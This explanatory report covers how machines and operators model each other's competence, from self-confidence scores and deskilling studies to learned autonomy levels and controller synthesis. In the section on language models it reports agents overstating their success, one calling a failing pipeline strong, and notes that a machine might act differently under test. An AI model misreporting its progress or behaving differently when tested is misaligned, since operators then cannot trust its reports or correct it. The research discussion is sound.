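Israelsen and colleagues developed a broader method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It has five factors: whether the software has interpreted the user's intentions correctly, whether its model of the world is accurate, whether its planning algorithm is good enough, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and what past experience suggests. Their running example is an autonomous doughnut truck that has to reach its destination without being caught by a motorcycle gang. The factor they work out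 most simply is the outcome assessment, which has five steps:

1. The operator, or another evaluator, sets the least acceptable outcome, $z^{\ast}$.
2. The software simulates the task many times, using its own model of the world and its own plan, and records the outcome $z$ of each run.
3. It computes $U$, the average amount by which outcomes exceed $z^{\ast}$, and $L$, the average amount by which they fall short. Both averages are over all runs, with a run on the other side of $z^{\ast}$ counting as zero.
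4. It converts these averages into a score between $-1$ and $1$:

$$I_O = \frac{U^k-L^k}{U^k+L^k}.$$

5. It translates the score into words for the operator, such as "good confidence".

The constant $k$ sets how sharply the score responds, and is 1 in these examples. Suppose the operator requires the drone to land with at least 20 minutes of battery left. In 80% of simulated flights it lands with 5 minutes more than that, and in 20% with 10 minutes less. Then $U = 0.8 \times 5 = 4$ and $L = 0.2 \times 10 = 2$, so the score is $(4-2)/(4+2) = 1/3$.

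Sets of flights with very different risks can get the same score. If the drone landed with 2 minutes to spare in 95% of flights and 19 minutes short in the other 5%, $U$ would be 1.9 and $L$ 0.95. The score would again be 1/3, although one flight in twenty would now end with a single minute of battery. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest variants of the score, including one that squares each margin before averaging, which gives large shortfalls more weight. With this variant, the first set of flights scores 0 and the second about $-0.65$.

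A low score can result from a hard task or a poor plan. In one simulation, the truck scored $-1$ because the planning algorithm had not finished computing a good plan, although the road network was manageable. A separate score therefore rates the planner by comparing its results with those expected from a trusted reference planner. The outcome score is reliable only if the planner is good, and both scores depend on the model of the world. If the drone's simulator leaves out glare, even 10,000 simulated flights will not reveal the problems glare causes on a sunny evening.

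User studies suggest that these reports help people, though the evidence comes from simple games. Israelsen and colleagues describe a study in which 255 online participants decided whether to authorise or cancel a truck's doughnut deliveries. The penalty was large if the truck was captured and small if they cancelled. Participants who saw both the outcome and planner scores completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more.

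In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 participants guided a simulated robot across a grid. Craters ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could drive the robot by hand, let it drive itself or abort the task. Before each task, the robot displayed a confidence statement based on 100 simulations, a random statement or nothing.

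Participants had significantly fewer failures with informed statements than with none. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22 and call it moderate, although their test statistic and sample size imply about 0.15. Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a statement, so they may have avoided some failures by giving up. That can still be the right choice, since an abort lost 3 points in the game and a failure lost 5. Trust did not rise significantly, but that is not necessarily bad, because an accurate report of low confidence should make people rely on a robot less. The analysis of failures left out the random statements, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the accuracy of the informed statements and how much from having any warning.

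### How well language models predict their own success

Researchers usually assess a language model's knowledge of its own ability by asking it to estimate its probability of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models gave this estimate for each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting it. Every model was poorly calibrated, overestimating its overall success rate, but most could discriminate better than chance between tasks they would solve and tasks they would not.

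*Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small language models with frontier models on two sets of command-line tasks, also found that all the models overestimated their success on both sets. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, predicted a success rate 13 percentage points too high on the first set and 15 points too high on the harder one. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the gaps were 38 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

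An operator could correct the predictions by subtracting the average overestimate from each, but only for tasks like those used to measure it, since the gaps were wider on the harder set. Subtracting the same amount from every prediction also leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot help the operator choose which tasks to check first.

Agents don't reliably judge their work better after finishing it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, despite using less information, though the difference was not always significant. Telling agents to look for bugs in the work, instead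 of asking whether it had succeeded, produced the best calibration.

Transcripts in *ResearchGym* (2026), an evaluation of agents on AI research tasks, suggest one reason finished work can mislead an agent. One agent wrote that its pipeline was in a "strong state" when its average return, the score on the task, was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline method. It made its optimistic statements after changing the code or launching a new job, not after testing the results. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training and continue with the same approach. An operator who reads only such progress notes would have little reason to step in.

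### Limits that nobody can list in advance

The pylon drone has one task and a manageable number of conditions, but a general-purpose software agent may receive any request a user can type, and no one can write an operational design domain that covers every request. Even for robots with a fixed task, Israelsen and colleagues argue that designers can't list every assumption on which success depends. There may be so many that checking them takes more computing than the task, and designers don't know beforehand which ones will matter. A broken assumption may also change the chance of success without deciding the outcome. For example, the doughnut truck may still get through if the gang's motorcycles break down.

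A machine can report its own limits when outsiders can't list them, but its reports may be wrong or misleading. Israelsen and colleagues concede that their competence scores come largely from the software's own version of the task, which may be wrong. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little competence overestimate themselves because they lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. Reports can also become misleading if training rewards a high competence score, since this may raise the score without raising the competence. One precaution is to avoid using the reports to improve the machine. DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked researchers in its Competency Aware Machine Learning programme for ways to validate competence reports in systems that did not use the reports to improve their own performance.

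Run-time monitoring can detect that something is wrong without a list of everything that could go wrong. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) had a robot compare its predicted position with its measured position every second. From this comparison it calculated a surprise index, the total probability of all positions that were less likely than the observed one. If the software predicts that the robot will have gone 10 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and it has gone 12, the index is about 0.05. When the index falls below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the task again and reports a new level of confidence to the operator.

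In simulation, the average index was 0.88 when the robot's model of its surroundings was accurate, 0.16 when it crossed rough ground that was missing from the model and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked its path. The index took about 0.003 seconds to compute, but each new outcome assessment took 46 seconds because it required ten runs of a detailed simulator. A higher threshold triggered more reassessments, which made the confidence estimates more accurate but required more computation. The experimenters did not count assessment time towards the robot's 60-second driving limit, but a car on a motorway, unlike the robot, can't stop and wait while it recalculates.

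Monitoring detects departures only in the quantities that designers choose to monitor. If glare made the software miss cracks, a monitor of the drone's position would show nothing unusual, because glare doesn't push the drone off course. The monitor would have to track something that glare affects, such as the brightness of the photographs. Designers therefore need to foresee where the effects of a failure would appear, even if they can't foresee every cause.

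Outside testing doesn't depend on the machine's account of itself. An independent tester compares the machine's results and stated confidence with what really happened, preferably on tasks from the operator's own work. If the machine could recognise a test and act differently, the tester also has to make the tests hard to tell from ordinary work. When a tester finds no errors in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about $3/n$, so a claim that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 trials without an error in each condition to which the claim applies.

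No tester can run 300 trials of everything a general-purpose agent might do, so its statement of competence should list the kinds of task tested and mark the rest as unknown. An operator can treat an unknown task like one in a failure region and check the result, at least until there are enough checked results to justify checking less. This increases oversight at first, especially for new kinds of work, but an agent's own prediction of success is not yet a good enough reason to skip the check.

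## Describing what the operator can do

The drone's software, or the engineers who design it, also need a description of the operator's competence that shows how often the operator catches errors under each condition, instead of one average.

The operator's skill, state and intention need separate estimates because they change at different speeds. Skill is what the operator can do when rested and attentive, and it usually changes over months or years. State covers workload, fatigue and attention, which can change within minutes. Intention is what the operator is trying to do now. If the operator misses a hairline crack because nobody explained what one looks like, training will help, but if the cause is tiredness, a break will help more. An operator who hasn't opened a photograph for five minutes may have stopped paying attention, in which case a reminder is useful, or may be busy planning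 to land before a storm, in which case it is a nuisance.

### Skill, and whether it lasts

The simplest way to model an operator's skill is to record past results and assume the operator will do equally well in future. That assumption fails if working with the machine changes the operator's skill. Some of the best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) searches the bowel for polyps with a camera. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the search.

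*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after, using only days when it was off and leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the software in place. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

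Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of detection were 31% lower. The average number of adenomas found per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change.

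This observational study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, the mix of patients and the season as other possible explanations for the fall in adenoma detection. Nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so some of the fall could reflect healthier patients. Statistical adjustment can't remove unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

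Even if the software caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and the change appeared within about three months, while they were still using AI on other days. Doctors who get used to a screen that marks polyps may search less carefully when it marks nothing. Such a change in attention might reverse much faster than a loss of ability.

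A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before using AI and 30.0% after they stopped using it. For the six experienced endoscopists, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.76 to 1.12, includes a modest decline but not the Polish estimate of 0.69.

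Both results may be right. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which a less careful search would probably miss first. The software also didn't improve the experienced endoscopists' detection rate, so they may never have come to rely on it. The seven less experienced endoscopists' detection rate did rise with the software, from 31.9% to 39.5%, but didn't change significantly after its removal. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result reassuring.

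The figures for each endoscopist in the Norwegian trial can also be used to test the assumption of constant skill. Using each endoscopist's own earlier rate to predict their rate after AI was removed gives an average error of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 7.9 points when the group's overall rate of 29.7% is used for everyone. Some endoscopists performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes their final rates unreliable. For the nine who performed at least 80, the errors are 4.2 and 7.8 points.

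A personal record is therefore a better guide than the group average, and much of its remaining error is probably chance. If an endoscopist's true detection rate stayed at 30%, the rates observed in two periods of 100 colonoscopies each would still differ by about 5 points on average. But the record also depends on the patients. Endoscopists who see many patients with inflammatory bowel disease find fewer polyps, however skilled they are. Testing the drone's operator with planted errors avoids this problem.

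### Three kinds of operator model

An operator's past results can't predict how they will perform in the next ten minutes. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe models that represent workload, trust, vigilance and boredom as hidden states, which engineers can't observe directly and have to infer. They acknowledge that these states are hard to define precisely and that their status is controversial, but consider them useful for designing and checking systems.

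| Kind of model | Data it needs | What it predicts | How to validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | The steps of the task, the screen layout and general findings about people | Response times and errors of a typical operator | Compare simulated results with those of people doing the same task |
| Markov model | Timed records of behaviour, with some independent measure of attention or workload | The probability of each state, now and at the next step | Compare predicted states or catch rates with new measurements |
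| Model learned from behaviour | Many past decisions and the conditions in which the operator made them | The operator's next decision | Predict decisions that played no part in fitting the model |

A cognitive architecture is a program that simulates how people perceive, think and act. It can include general regularities such as Fitts' law, which relates the time $T$ needed to reach a target to its distance $D$ and width $W$:

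$$T = a + b\log_2(D/W).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from experiments. According to this formula, a button that is twice as far away takes no longer to reach if it is also twice as wide. EPIC, one of the architectures that Wang and Pinto mention, includes the psychological refractory period, a short time after one signal in which a person can't respond normally to another. The drone's designers could use such a program to estimate how much longer an operator would take to answer a question that arrived just after an alarm. They can do this before the drone exists, which also makes architectures a natural starting point for virtual twins of operators. But the program simulates a typical person, who may be unlike the drone's actual operator.

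In a Markov model, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. For example, suppose an operator is either attentive or drifting. Between one check and the next, an attentive operator starts to drift with probability 0.02, and a drifting operator becomes attentive again with probability 0.08. In the long run, the operator is attentive for $0.08/(0.02+0.08) = 80\%$ of checks. If the operator's catch rate is 95% when attentive and 70% when drifting, the average is 90%, the figure used for the drone so far.

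The software can update this estimate as it records what the operator does. Suppose an attentive operator approves a finding in under five seconds 10% of the time, and a drifting operator 60% of the time. After one such approval, the probability that the operator is attentive falls from 80% to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6} = 40\%,$$

and the expected catch rate falls to 80%. A second quick approval on the next check brings the two figures down to about 12% and 73%.

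The accuracy of these figures depends on the probabilities used in the model. Attentive operators approve easy photographs quickly, so a model that ignores difficulty will wrongly classify them as drifting. The constant probability of drifting also conflicts with evidence that attention declines over a long watch, though a designer could make it depend on the time since the last break. Engineers can use a model like this to compute when the machine should act or ask, a method called controller synthesis.

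Models learned from behaviour don't need a theory of attention. One of the oldest is the lens model, from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in 1952, which describes a person's judgment as a weighted sum of cues. A second weighted sum relates the same cues to the true outcome. For the drone, let $g$ be 1 in glare and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be 1 in wind and 0 otherwise. The operator's estimate that a finding is right, and the true probability, are then

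$$h = a_0 + a_1 g + a_2 w, \qquad p = b_0 + b_1 g + b_2 w.$$

The drone's error rates give $b_0 = 0.99$, $b_1 = -0.19$ and $b_2 = 0$. An operator who blames the wind might have $a_0 = 0.99$, $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = -0.19$. Comparing the two sets of weights reveals the false belief. The software can estimate the operator's weights by asking for a confidence rating on each finding, but it needs data from varied weather. If every windy evening is also overcast, data from those evenings can't separate the two cues. The estimates also go out of date when the operator learns something.

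*Human-CPS*, Seshia's overview of human cyber-physical systems, lists as open questions whether descriptions of people should be data-driven or model-based and how to validate them. A model that predicts average response time well may still fail to predict when a particular operator is about to miss a crack, so validation should test the prediction the machine will use.

### Sensing workload and fatigue at work

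Workload is roughly the relation between the mental resources a task requires and those the person has available. Wang and Pinto report that the prevailing theory divides these resources into separate pools, such as one for seeing and one for hearing. Checking photographs should therefore interfere more with watching a second drone than with listening to the radio, a difference that a single workload score would not show.

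Performance alone is a poor measure of workload, because people do worse when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. Questionnaires interrupt the task, and many researchers have therefore turned to sensors. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload in a simulated surveillance task. Rauffet also studies how people regulate their own workload. This matters for oversight because an operator who is falling behind may check fewer photographs, which would keep their heart rate normal but let more errors through.

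Outside the laboratory, results are much weaker for mental workload than for physical fatigue. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of worker sensing in manufacturing, describes a study of 43 workers in a real factory. Wearable sensors recorded heart activity, skin temperature and movement, and software predicted several levels of physical fatigue. But models trained on one demographic group did significantly worse on others. For mental workload, the survey cites a 2025 review that found no way to assess it reliably across different workplaces. Brain sensors and eye trackers need special equipment, and movement disturbs their signals. Heart rate variability and the skin's electrical activity are easier to record, but most of the available data comes from laboratories or from people sitting still.

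Pereira and colleagues give no error rates for factory use and find that most validation still takes place under controlled conditions. A detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. If an operator is overloaded 5% of the time, and a detector recognises 90% of those moments but raises an alarm in 10% of the others, only 32% of its alarms are correct. If a factory's dust, noise and movement worsened those rates to 80% and 20%, the share would fall to 17%. A machine that took over at every alarm would then interrupt an operator who was not overloaded about five times out of six.

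*Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) cites research by Morando and colleagues in which drivers paid less attention to the road and had less control of the steering wheel immediately after switching on automated driving. A model of the driver built from manual driving would be wrong from that moment. Pfister takes such findings as a reason to monitor drivers, and also mentions a system that warns operators of a coming task so that they can shift their attention in time.

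### The privacy objection

A machine that estimates fatigue needs data about a worker's body and behaviour, and an employer can use the same data for other purposes. Pfister gives the example of Amazon, which monitored warehouse workers to track and assess their performance. Sensors that let a factory send help after an accident also show where each person went and how fast they moved. Workers have little power to refuse monitoring. Pereira and colleagues warn that monitoring without transparency can make people distrust the whole system because they fear for their jobs and privacy.

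Pfister proposes building the limits in from the start. Engineers would record the values of everyone affected, including managers and workers, when they set the requirements, and later verify that the running system respects them. This would at least expose conflicts, such as that between security and people's freedom to direct their own work. The proposal is a plan for doctoral research, and Pfister has yet to evaluate it in practice. It also doesn't settle whose values should prevail when a manager wants the data and a worker objects.

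Pereira and colleagues want employers to consult workers before installing such a system and to let them override its decisions. They treat privacy law as a constraint on the design and want field trials to test whether these safeguards protect workers' autonomy. An override protects workers from a bad decision about their next task, but it doesn't stop anyone from keeping their heart-rate data.

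Collecting less data is a simpler remedy. The drone's software could estimate attention from the timing of approvals, which it needs to record anyway, and delete the estimate at the end of the shift. Performance data can be sensitive too. A catch rate measured with planted errors is probably more dangerous to someone's job than a pulse reading, so the employer should decide in advance who may see it and whether it can affect pay or dismissal. Operators who expect punishment have a reason to check more carefully when they suspect a test, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

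### A robot's model of its teammates

In 2017, researchers at Tufts, Kansas State and Vanderbilt universities published a framework for combining skill, state and intention in a robot's software. Their main example is an emergency with thousands of casualties, in which robots and paramedics sort victims by urgency. The software stores logical statements about:

- what each team member can do, perceive and tends to do;
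- what each currently knows, believes, intends and is doing, along with workload and exhaustion;
- what each must or may do, including who can give orders to whom;
- the activities and equipment that the task involves;
- the role each member has in the team.

A statement about ability can be specific to a situation. $\text{CAPABLE}(A,\varphi,\sigma)$ means that team member $A$ can bring about result $\varphi$ in situation $\sigma$. For the pylons, the software could store that the operator can find a crack in a clear photograph, without storing that the operator can find one in a photograph taken in glare.

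Rules update these statements when something happens. For example, if one member proposes a goal and another accepts it, the software records that both believe the second member now has that goal. Suppose a paramedic orders one robot to go to a treatment area and a second robot to follow the first. If somebody asks the second robot where it is going, it can combine the two orders and name the treatment area. The robots share one store of statements, but people have to observe changes or be told about them. When two statements conflict, the software may keep the later one or remove both.

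The framework also estimates workload from sensor data. People under a higher workload speak faster and leave more sentences unfinished, and their heart rate varies less. The software converts these measurements into scores from 0 to 100, where 85 or more counts as extreme overload. If a paramedic reaches that level, the software can look for a task that a robot could do instead, such as reporting to the team leader. It cannot measure visual workload directly, so it predicts this from the task and the person's skills. The lack of a direct measure is a serious gap for the drone's operator, whose work is mostly visual.

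The researchers had built and tested only parts of the framework. A team of explosives-detecting robots used its method for assigning tasks, and a later version for hazardous materials added workload values. In separate work, at least two robots kept a shared set of beliefs but did not monitor anyone's workload. The comparison of rescue robots with and without a model of their teammates is a written scenario, so it is no evidence that the complete framework would reduce interruptions or errors.

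One of the update rules would also let the pylon drone's software store its operator's mistakes. The framework assumes that team members are truthful, so a robot's software accepts as true whatever a teammate tells it, but a truthful operator can still be mistaken. If the operator wrongly blames the wind for the drone's errors, the software will store that explanation, and both models will be wrong in the same way. Even if the drone's test results contradicted the explanation, a rule that keeps the later entry would replace them with the operator's remark.

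## Deciding who acts, when the machine asks and how control passes

With an estimate of how often its findings are wrong and another of how often the operator catches errors, the drone's software can work out when to ask for a check. Let $q$ be the probability that a finding is wrong, $c$ the operator's catch rate, $L$ the cost of an error that gets through and $k$ the cost of a check, with both costs in minutes. Without a check, the expected cost of a finding is $qL$. With one, it is $k+q(1-c)L$, because some errors get past the operator. Asking pays when the first figure is larger than the second, which simplifies to

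$$qcL > k, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{k}{cL}.$$

The asking threshold is $k/(cL)$. A check takes half a minute and catches 90% of errors. If an error wastes 10 minutes, the threshold is $0.5/(0.9\times10)$, or 5.6%. The drone's findings are wrong 20% of the time in glare and 1% in clear light, so it asks only in glare. Checks then take 20 minutes of a shift and the 2.4 remaining errors waste 24, for a total of 44 minutes. The total would be about 110 minutes if every finding were checked and 96 if none were.

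| Situation | Asking threshold | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5.6% | Asks in glare only |
| Software puts its error rate in glare at 4% | 5.6% | Never asks |
| Tired operator catches 20% of errors | 25% | Never asks |
| An error costs 1,000 minutes | 0.06% | Always asks |

If the drone estimates its error rate in glare at 4%, it doesn't ask the operator, and all eight of those errors go through. An estimate of 10% would also be badly calibrated, but the drone would still ask, so miscalibration matters here only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. The operator can apply the same formula to their own estimate of the drone's error rate.

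When the operator is tired, the drone is right not to ask, but its errors remain, so it needs another remedy. A remedy that takes $k'$ minutes and removes a share $r$ of the errors is worth $qrL-k'$ minutes per photograph. Suppose a second pass from the shaded side takes one minute and corrects 80% of the errors. In glare, this pass is worth 0.6 minutes per photograph, compared with 1.3 for a check by an alert operator and $-0.1$ for a check by the tired one. The second pass becomes the better choice once the operator's catch rate falls below 55%.

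The formula treats each question separately, although an extra question can lower the catch rate for all the others. This matters most when errors are serious and the drone asks about all 200 photographs. A designer should therefore measure the catch rate at the number of questions the rule produces. Operators also sometimes overturn correct findings. If they did this 2% of the time and lost 10 minutes each time, the threshold would rise from 5.6% to 7.6%. The time lost to a check also depends on when the drone asks. If an interruption during a difficult landing takes 2 minutes of the operator's time, the threshold is 22% and the drone should save its question for later, since a photograph can wait.

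### Whether the person or the machine should delegate

Either party could apply the rule, but a person needs an accurate model of their own ability as well as the machine's to do so. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared the two arrangements using image classification. The AI was better than the people when each worked alone. When the AI chose which images to pass to people, the pair did better than the AI by itself, even if the person was a weak classifier. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, they did not benefit, because they misjudged which images they could classify correctly. Dislike of algorithms didn't explain the difference, since participants seemed to welcome the help and followed a consistent strategy.

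The drone's operator could make the same mistake. Suppose the operator is right about 70% of photographs taken in glare but believes it is 90%. The operator knows that the drone is right only 80% of the time, so they take over all 40 photographs and make 12 errors, where the drone would have made 8. Knowing the drone's accuracy makes the result worse here because the operator overestimates their own.

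This supports letting the machine delegate, but only if it is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Language models that overestimate their chances of success on nearly every task would seldom ask for help.

He, Song and colleagues (2023) tried to correct both parties' beliefs in *Interaction of Thoughts*. Their system divides an image-labelling task into scenarios of differing difficulty. The person and the AI each propose a way to group the scenarios, and a negotiation merges the proposals into one assignment of work. In a three-phase user study, the assignments came close to matching the real abilities of the person and the AI within a few rounds, and both accuracy and speed improved. Participants also came to understand the AI's abilities and their own better. A flight usually can't wait for a negotiation, but an operator and a drone could settle in advance who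 judges which photographs.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

Someone must measure error rates and catch rates before a threshold can be set. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a machine that learns from the operator's responses. The main version has four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, the person performs the action. With verified autonomy, the machine must get approval before it acts. With supervised autonomy, it acts while a person watches and can override it. With unsupervised autonomy, it acts with nobody watching.

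The software combines three models. One describes the task: the possible situations and actions, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and its cost. Another lists the levels of autonomy that the machine may use for each action in each situation. The third predicts how the person will respond at each level and what that response costs them. The software then repeats five steps:

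1. It finds the plan with the lowest expected cost, including the person's effort. The plan specifies an action and a level of autonomy for every situation, and uses only permitted levels.
2. It carries out the next action at the chosen level.
3. It records the person's response, which is approval or refusal at the verified level, and an override or no intervention at the supervised level. It uses this record to improve its predictions.
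4. It sometimes considers moving one level up or down, with a higher probability if its model predicts that the new level will cost less.
5. If the new level is not yet permitted, it asks the person for permission before trying it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), keeps the restriction to permitted levels.

The best level of autonomy can be at either extreme. Suppose a delivery robot asks for approval to cross a road, each request takes the person half a minute, and the person refuses 40% of the time. A refusal leaves the robot where it was, so it needs $1/0.6$ requests on average, which take 0.83 minutes. If the person can steer it across in 0.7 minutes, giving the robot no autonomy takes less of the person's time than answering its requests. At a crossing where the person always approves, asking changes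 nothing, so the robot may as well cross by itself.

Basich and colleagues define the machine's competence as the cheapest level of autonomy when its predictions of the person are correct:

$$\chi(s,a)=\arg\min_{l} Q(s,a,l;\lambda^{H}).$$

Here $Q$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ at level $l$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda^{H}$ gives the true probabilities of the person's responses. They prove that the software eventually finds this level if every situation keeps recurring, the predictions settle on the true probabilities, and the person is willing to permit each level between the starting one and the best one.

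They tested the method in simulation. In one experiment, a robot delivered packages across a campus, where it met crossings with varying traffic and doors that it might or might not be allowed to open. At first, it could either ask for approval or leave these obstacles to the person. The share of its actions at each level changed as follows when it repeated the same delivery:

| Delivery | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
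|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The robot stopped asking for approval after about 275 responses from the simulated person. By then it used the best level in nearly all the situations it could still encounter, and in about 90% of all situations on the campus. When the start and destination changed with every delivery, it needed about 375 responses and 450 deliveries to approach 100% across the campus. In a second simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. It reached the best level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 responses.

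These reductions in oversight are large, but the simulated people gave consistent feedback, and Basich and colleagues left experiments with real people and a car for later. Their proof allows for early mistakes by the person, provided the responses eventually stabilize, but the stable responses need not be correct. Basich and colleagues point out that a person who underrates the machine will hold it at a lower level of autonomy than it could handle.

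An operator who overrates the machine causes the opposite problem. If the drone's operator approved everything out of habit, the software would learn that questions in glare never change the outcome and would propose to stop asking them. Unless the software's model of the task included the extra errors in glare, the drone would then work unsupervised where it is least reliable, and the software would get no more feedback that might correct the mistake.

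The software can only learn distinctions that it can detect. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart. A person who approves only the push doors is consistent, but the approvals look random to the robot, so it will probably keep needing help at both kinds. A drone that doesn't record glare would have the same problem.

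### Planning around a model of the operator

In controller synthesis, an algorithm takes a description of the machine, the operator and the goal and computes a plan before the mission begins. Fu and Topcu (2014) used this method in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* to switch control between a person and a machine while balancing the person's effort against performance. Their model includes changes in the operator's cognitive state.

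Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, give a more detailed example. A drone surveys a road network with six waypoints, while an operator steers its camera and judges the images. The operator model works like this:

1. For each image, the operator's workload is low or high with equal probability.
2. The operator gets a good image 90% of the time under low workload and 80% under high workload.
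3. After a set number of images, such as 10, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by a factor such as 0.7.
4. If the image is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again, which takes 10 units of time. If it is good, the drone flies on, at 60 units for each stretch of road.
5. At three of the waypoints, the operator chooses the next road, with fixed probabilities. Elsewhere, the drone's plan determines the route.

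Feng and colleagues combined this with a model of the drone's 63 possible positions. The combined model had about 60,000 states, and a program called PRISM searched it for the best plan. For a mission to three of the waypoints, the fastest plan took about 400 units of time and entered a restricted zone 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zone entirely took at least 1,040 units. The operator can choose any compromise between these two plans, and PRISM will produce a plan for it.

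Fatigue affected these results less than the operator's choice of roads did. A rested operator gets a good image 85% of the time, so bad images add about 1.8 units of time at each waypoint. A tired operator gets one 59.5% of the time, and the delay is 6.8 units. The extra 5 units are less than a tenth of the time needed for one stretch of road, whereas a poor choice of road can add several stretches.

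The program also produced different plans for different operators. For a cautious operator who always avoided restricted zones, the best plan used 8 units of fuel. For one who tended to enter them, perhaps through lack of training, the best plan flew through a zone and used 5 units. Zahedi and colleagues would call this model following, because the plan leaves the operator's beliefs as they are. But if the operator enters the zone by mistake, a warning would be better than a plan that relies on the mistake to save fuel.

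Fixed probabilities may be wrong for a new operator or an unexpected event. Feng and colleagues therefore also computed plans for the worst choices an operator could make, treating the mission as a game between two players. An operator with complete freedom could send the drone in circles forever. To rule this out, they assumed the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone with some probability, which an engineer could measure in training. The more often the operator delegated, the faster the mission. With no delegation, the worst case took around 3,500 units of time. As a middle option between fixed probabilities and the worst case, engineers can specify a range of plausible behaviour, find the behaviour in that range that most harms the mission, and collect more data about it.

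Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators. They acknowledge that their numbers are fictional, though chosen to fit general trends in human factors research. The experiments show that the computation works, but not that it helps in practice. The code is also easy to get wrong. In the game version published in PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a tired operator under high workload gets a good image every time, because both outcomes lead to the same state. This looks like a typo and may not have been in the code behind the published results.

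In this example the operator judges every image, so the plan doesn't include a choice about whether to ask. A designer could add that choice for the pylon drone, along with the second pass from the shaded side. Because the algorithm plans the whole mission, it could also account for the fatigue that a question now will cause later, which the asking threshold leaves out.

### When to hand over, and what to tell the operator

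Even a good plan can fail when control passes between person and machine. Feng and colleagues cite the crash of a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed aircraft. Its operator had commanded it to taxi at 6 knots, but automated mission-planning software accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway.

A car that approaches a problem it can't handle has to hand control within seconds to a driver who may be doing something else. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose a way to give the driver more time. A planning program simulates where the car's current decisions will lead. A second component uses a formal description of roads and traffic to search the predicted situations for dangerous patterns, and rates how critical they are. If the car is heading for a situation it can't reliably handle, the planner first looks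 for another course of action. If it finds one, the car doesn't need to hand over control or interrupt the driver.

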